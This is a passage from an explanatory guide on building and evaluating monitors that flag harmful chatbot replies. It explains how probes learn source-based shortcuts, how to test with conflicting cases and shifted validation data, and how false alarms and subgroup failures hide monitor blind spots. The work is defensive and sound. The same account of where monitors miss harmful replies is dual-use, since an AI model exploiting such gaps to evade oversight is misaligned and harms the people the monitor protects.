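| Harmless | 800 | 3,200 | 3,800 |

Only 60 of the 4,200 harmful replies are about repairs. A reply's source also predicts its label. A rule that calls every tester conversation harmful and everything else harmless correctly labels 10,200 of the 12,000 replies, or 85%, compared with 65% for calling everything harmless. Ranking replies only by source, with tester conversations highest and ordinary chats lowest, would give an AUROC of 0.87. A probe that scores 0.87 on a random split of the pool may therefore have learned nothing about injury.

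A large difference in label shares between data sources is a warning sign. In chest X-ray experiments by Compton and colleagues, adding data from a second hospital tended to do more harm the lower that hospital's disease rate was relative to the first's. Predictions from a simple formula based on the disease and the ratio of the two rates correlated at 0.57 with the measured changes in worst-group accuracy, so there were many exceptions.

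### Predicting the source

A model can exploit these differences only if it can recognize the source. To test whether it can, the company trains a classifier to predict each reply's source and tests it on new replies. Computer-vision researchers have long used this check. *A First Look at Dataset Bias in License Plate Recognition* (2022) describes an experiment called "Name That Dataset!", in which a classifier had to identify which of 12 collections an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Researchers have since applied the check to brain scans and text, according to *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026). On Fomin's 18 prompt collections, the source classifier was almost always right, compared with 5.6% of the time for guessing.

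A small sample can make sources look more alike than they are, because a classifier trained on little data is worse at telling them apart. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) found that classifiers trained to identify which dataset an image came from became more accurate on new images when they had more training data. The company should also remove duplicates before testing, since a reply that appears in two sources stays in the training set when one of them is left out. Fomin found that 10.5% of the benchmark was exact duplicates across collections, all benign.

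Suppose the company's classifier identifies the source correctly 95% of the time and its errors fall evenly on the other two sources. Predictions of the label from the predicted source are then right 83% of the time, almost as often as predictions from the true source. The 83% matters more than the 95%, because recognizing the source does no harm unless it helps predict the label.

The check compares sources, so it can't find bias in a single dataset, as *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) points out. A developer with only one source can instead test whether other recorded properties, such as the reply's length or the language model that wrote it, predict the label.

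Similarity alone doesn't show whether a source will help. A more direct test is to train on the candidate source alone and measure accuracy on the target data. Across pairs of hospitals, Shen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.47 between the result of this test and the effect of adding the source to the target hospital's own data.

### Measuring transfer between kinds

The company next has a language model write 100 harmful and 100 harmless replies of each kind. It trains a probe on each kind and tests it on the others. Checkervarty uses the resulting transfer AUROC, *T*, to estimate how much data a mixed training set needs. With *K* equally common kinds, the mixture needs about

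$$R = 1 + 2(K-1)(1-T)$$

times as many examples as a set made up only of the kind in the test. *R* is 1 when transfer is perfect and *K* when it is no better than chance. The estimate was within a factor of two of the measured ratio for 12 of 14 test datasets when the training conversations were real, and for 8 of 13 when they were synthetic.

Suppose probes for weapons, drugs and self-harm score 0.93 on one another, but transfer to or from repairs is only 0.65. For repairs, *R* = 1 + 2 × 3 × 0.35 = 3.1. For the other three kinds, *T* averages 0.84 and *R* is about 2. These ratios would be manageable if the kinds were equally common, since Checkervarty's probes achieved half their gain with 7 to 17 examples of the matching kind. But repairs make up only one in 70 of the company's harmful replies, and examples of other kinds are a poor substitute for them. The company therefore needs more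 replies about repairs, and another collection about weapons would add little.

### Building matched pairs and conflicting cases

For each kind, the company has one language model write a safe and an unsafe answer to the same request, in similar words and at similar length. It then lists the shortcuts it suspects and writes cases in which each cue contradicts the label:

- For the testers' style, it writes harmless replies in that style and harmful replies in the style of ordinary chats.
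- For alarming words, it writes harmless replies that mention poison or overdoses and dangerous advice that mentions neither.
- For refusals, it writes replies that open by refusing and then give the dangerous instructions anyway.

The style and vocabulary cases, like the compliance cases for lie probes, come in both directions so that the probe doesn't learn the opposite shortcut.

The company should keep some kinds of conflicting case out of the training data and use them only in tests. Otherwise a good score may mean only that the training data removed the cues the company thought of. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) trained models that read images and text on images that contradict spurious correlations, then tested them on correlations absent from training. Accuracy on the unseen correlations rose as the share of these images grew, but accuracy on ordinary images fell. The company should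 therefore train monitors with several proportions of conflicting cases and test each monitor on ordinary replies too.

### Comparing versions at equal size

The company now trains three versions of the probe on 1,200 replies each, half of them harmful. The single-source version uses only tester conversations. The balanced version uses 200 harmful and 200 harmless replies from each source. The pooled version keeps the original link between source and label, so testers account for 457 of its 600 harmful replies but only 62 of its 600 harmless ones. The company then repeats the comparison with the largest sets it can build while keeping half the replies harmful. It leaves out the matched pairs at this stage so the comparison measures only the effect of the sources.

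The table shows average accuracy on replies mixed in the same proportions as the original pool. It also shows the lowest accuracy among six groups (the harmful and harmless replies from each source).

| Version | Training replies | Average accuracy | Lowest accuracy | Group with lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers only | 1,200 | 82.6% | 64% | Harmful, health forum |
| Balanced | 1,200 | 86.2% | 76% | Harmful, ordinary chats |
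| Pooled | 1,200 | 89.7% | 48% | Harmful, ordinary chats |
| Testers only | 1,600 | 83.5% | 65% | Harmful, health forum |
| Balanced | 3,600 | 88.9% | 79% | Harmful, ordinary chats |
| Pooled | 8,400 | 92.0% | 55% | Harmful, ordinary chats |

The pooled version has the highest average at both sizes, but it misses about half the harmful replies in ordinary chats, which is where the probe will run. At 1,200 replies, every version has the same number of examples and the same share of harmful ones, so the 28-point gap between the balanced and pooled versions must come from how the labels are spread across the sources.

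The larger sets show whether more data makes up for the shortcut. Here it doesn't, since the pooled version reaches only 55% even with 8,400 replies. If the pooled version had overtaken the balanced one in the worst group, the company should have kept the extra data. The company should also keep the single-source version in the comparison, because balancing data from two hospitals did not always beat using data from one. In the data from Compton and colleagues, balancing helped most when the hospitals' disease rates differed most.

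With 200 test replies per group, an accuracy of 76% has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the difference between 76% and 79% could be due to chance. The company should also repeat each training run with different random samples.

### Validation data that contains a shift

The company also has to choose settings for the probe, such as which layer to read and how strongly to penalize large weights. If it chooses them using a random split of the pool, it will tend to pick settings that favor the shortcut, because the shortcut can be the more accurate rule on such data, as style was in the earlier two-source example.

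Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, showed how much this choice matters. They trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods of learning from several domains. One of their datasets, Colored MNIST, consists of handwritten digits whose color predicts the label to a degree that varies between domains. One of the methods, invariant risk minimization (IRM), looks for features that have the same relation to the label in every domain. The table shows accuracy on new domains of Colored MNIST:

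| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| New examples from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training domain, left out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Examples from the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% |

The first and third rows report results for networks chosen from the same 20 trained networks for each method and test domain. Some of the IRM networks therefore did much better on the new domains than those selected by validation on the training domains. The last row isn't a fair measure of performance because its networks were chosen using data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited this advantage by allowing only one evaluation on the test domain per network.

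Validating by leaving out one domain at a time did worst on Colored MNIST. *OoD-Bench* (2021) points out that this dataset has only two training domains, so leaving one out greatly reduces the training data. On the other six datasets, the average accuracy of ordinary training was only 0.8 points lower with this method than with validation on the training domains. The company has only three sources, so it should not rely on this method alone.

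The company can also reserve validation data that matches neither the training data nor the final test, as *OoD-Bench* does. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) uses a validation set in which the strength of the spurious correlation falls between its strength in training and in the test. The company could use a mixture of conflicting cases and chats from a later month. It would then choose the settings with the highest accuracy in the worst validation domain, a rule that *WOODS* (2022) uses.

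The final test needs data that played no part in these choices, preferably from several domains. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends using several test domains because it is harder to fit the settings to all of them by accident. The company also has to pay to label the test data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested methods that estimate a model's accuracy on new data without labels and found that they failed when groups in the data had strong spurious correlations.

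### Failures that an overall score hides

Even a test on shifted data can mislead if the company looks only at the overall score. Models that do better on familiar data usually also do better on shifted data, and some researchers have taken this as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with up to 4,200 models per dataset, by searching the shifted test data for large subsets on which the models that do better on familiar data do worse.

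For chest X-rays, the correlation between accuracy on familiar and shifted data was 0.86 over the whole shifted test set, but −0.60 on a subset with 77% of the images. The correlation also reversed on about 25,000 of the 52,823 test comments in CivilComments, where models that scored better on familiar data tended to do worse.

A search over so many subsets could find a reversal by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues checked the result on models that weren't used in the search. For the X-rays, the reversal was weaker but still present when the two sets of models had different architectures. The examples that models most often got wrong gave a correlation near zero, so general difficulty doesn't explain the reversal either. The company has too few models for such a search, but it can report every result separately by source, kind and wording.

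AUROC can hide a failure because it summarizes performance over all thresholds, while a monitor runs at one. In Karne's tests on indirectly worded requests, one activation probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary prompts, it caught only 22% of the requests that the language model answered.

### Counting false alarms

Suppose the chatbot has a million conversations a day and 100 of them contain a harmful reply. If the probe flags 1% of the harmless conversations, it raises about 10,000 false alarms a day (0.01 × 999,900). If it also catches 90 of the 100 harmful conversations, reviewers have to read about 112 flagged conversations for every harmful one they find. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.009%.

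A test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies hides this problem. *ConformalGuard* (2026) tested an email classifier on a more realistic mixture, in which 2% of messages were phishing. A more careful method of setting the threshold reduced false alarms from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails. Even the lower rate would produce 5,800 false alarms in a million conversations.

The threshold also has to suit the traffic the monitor will be used on. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guardrail for AI agents based on text similarity. Its threshold produced no alarms on 192 harmless calibration cases for either of two models. On harmless cases with new request templates and source formats, the same threshold flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of the other's. Sampling error can't easily explain these false alarms, since zero alarms in 192 cases would normally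 suggest a rate below about 1.6%. For the first model, moving to this stricter threshold had also cut the number of harmful cases caught from 11 of 19 to 1.

In Fomin's leave-one-source-out tests, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 for some collections to 0.73 for another. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the probe flagged 0.4% of the everyday instructions in Dolly and 17.4% of the Enron emails. If emails made up 5% of a product's traffic and the rest resembled Dolly, the overall false-positive rate would be 1.25%, and emails would cause about 70% of the false alarms. A team that set its threshold using only Dolly would not see the false alarms from emails.

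The calibration data therefore has to include ordinary harmless traffic even when the training set is narrow. The company could draw 100,000 recent conversations at random. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the threshold would depend on only the ten highest-scoring harmless ones. The sample would also contain about ten harmful conversations, so reviewers should read the highest-scoring conversations in the sample and remove any harmful ones before setting the threshold.

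Adding a second monitor may not help much. Karne tested monitors on 344 rewritten requests. The best single monitor missed 153 at a false-positive rate of 1%. The best pair, which flagged a request if either monitor did, missed 108, but its false-positive rate was 1.8%. At that rate, the single monitor missed only 116.

### Differences between probes, guard models and reward models

Activation probes are quick to train, so a developer can run every comparison. The choice of which token the probe reads also belongs in the worst-source comparison. At one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin's probe was right on 65% of HarmBench's harmful requests when it read the last token of the prompt, and on 43% when it read the end of the user's message. On a collection of email attacks, it was right on 29% at the last token and 71% at the end of the user's message. Scores may also need recalibration, because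 McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes' calibration varied between datasets.

Fine-tuning a guard model takes more compute than training a small probe, so a developer can first compare candidate training sets with probes, then fine-tune the guard on the best two or three. The probe results are only a guide, since a guard may learn different shortcuts from the same data. If the developer starts from an existing guard, the new set can be narrower because the guard has already learned from a broad one. The tests then need to include the guard's older tasks, because some training sets in Karne's experiments made the guard worse at them.

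For a reward model, instead of running the source check, the developer should test within each topic whether length, formatting or the writer's identity predicts the chosen answer. A reward model that only ranks answers has no false-alarm threshold, so instead of using one, the developer needs to optimize a language model against the reward and examine the answers that model then produces.

### When to broaden the training set

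The tests can also show whether the training set needs more variety and, if so, what kind.

| Test result | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Low accuracy on one kind of harm, even in matched pairs | Too few examples of that kind | Add matched pairs of that kind |
| Low accuracy on a left-out source, but good results on conflicting cases | An unfamiliar format or topic | Add that format or topic with both labels |
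| Many ordinary conversations score above harmful ones | Harmless examples are too narrow | Add ordinary harmless traffic |
| Low accuracy mainly on conflicting cases | A shortcut | Add examples that contradict the cue in both directions |
| The full pool beats the balanced set in the worst group | Balancing discarded useful examples | Restore some of the discarded data |

Suppose that after the company adds the matched pairs to the balanced set, the probe is right on 88% of new pairs about weapons, drugs and self-harm, but only 61% of new pairs about repairs. The poor transfer measured earlier suggests that the probe needs more repair examples. To check this, the company can add 100 repair pairs to one copy of the training set and 100 pairs about weapons to another. If only the repair pairs improve accuracy on repairs, the company should collect more of them, covering different appliances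 and tools.
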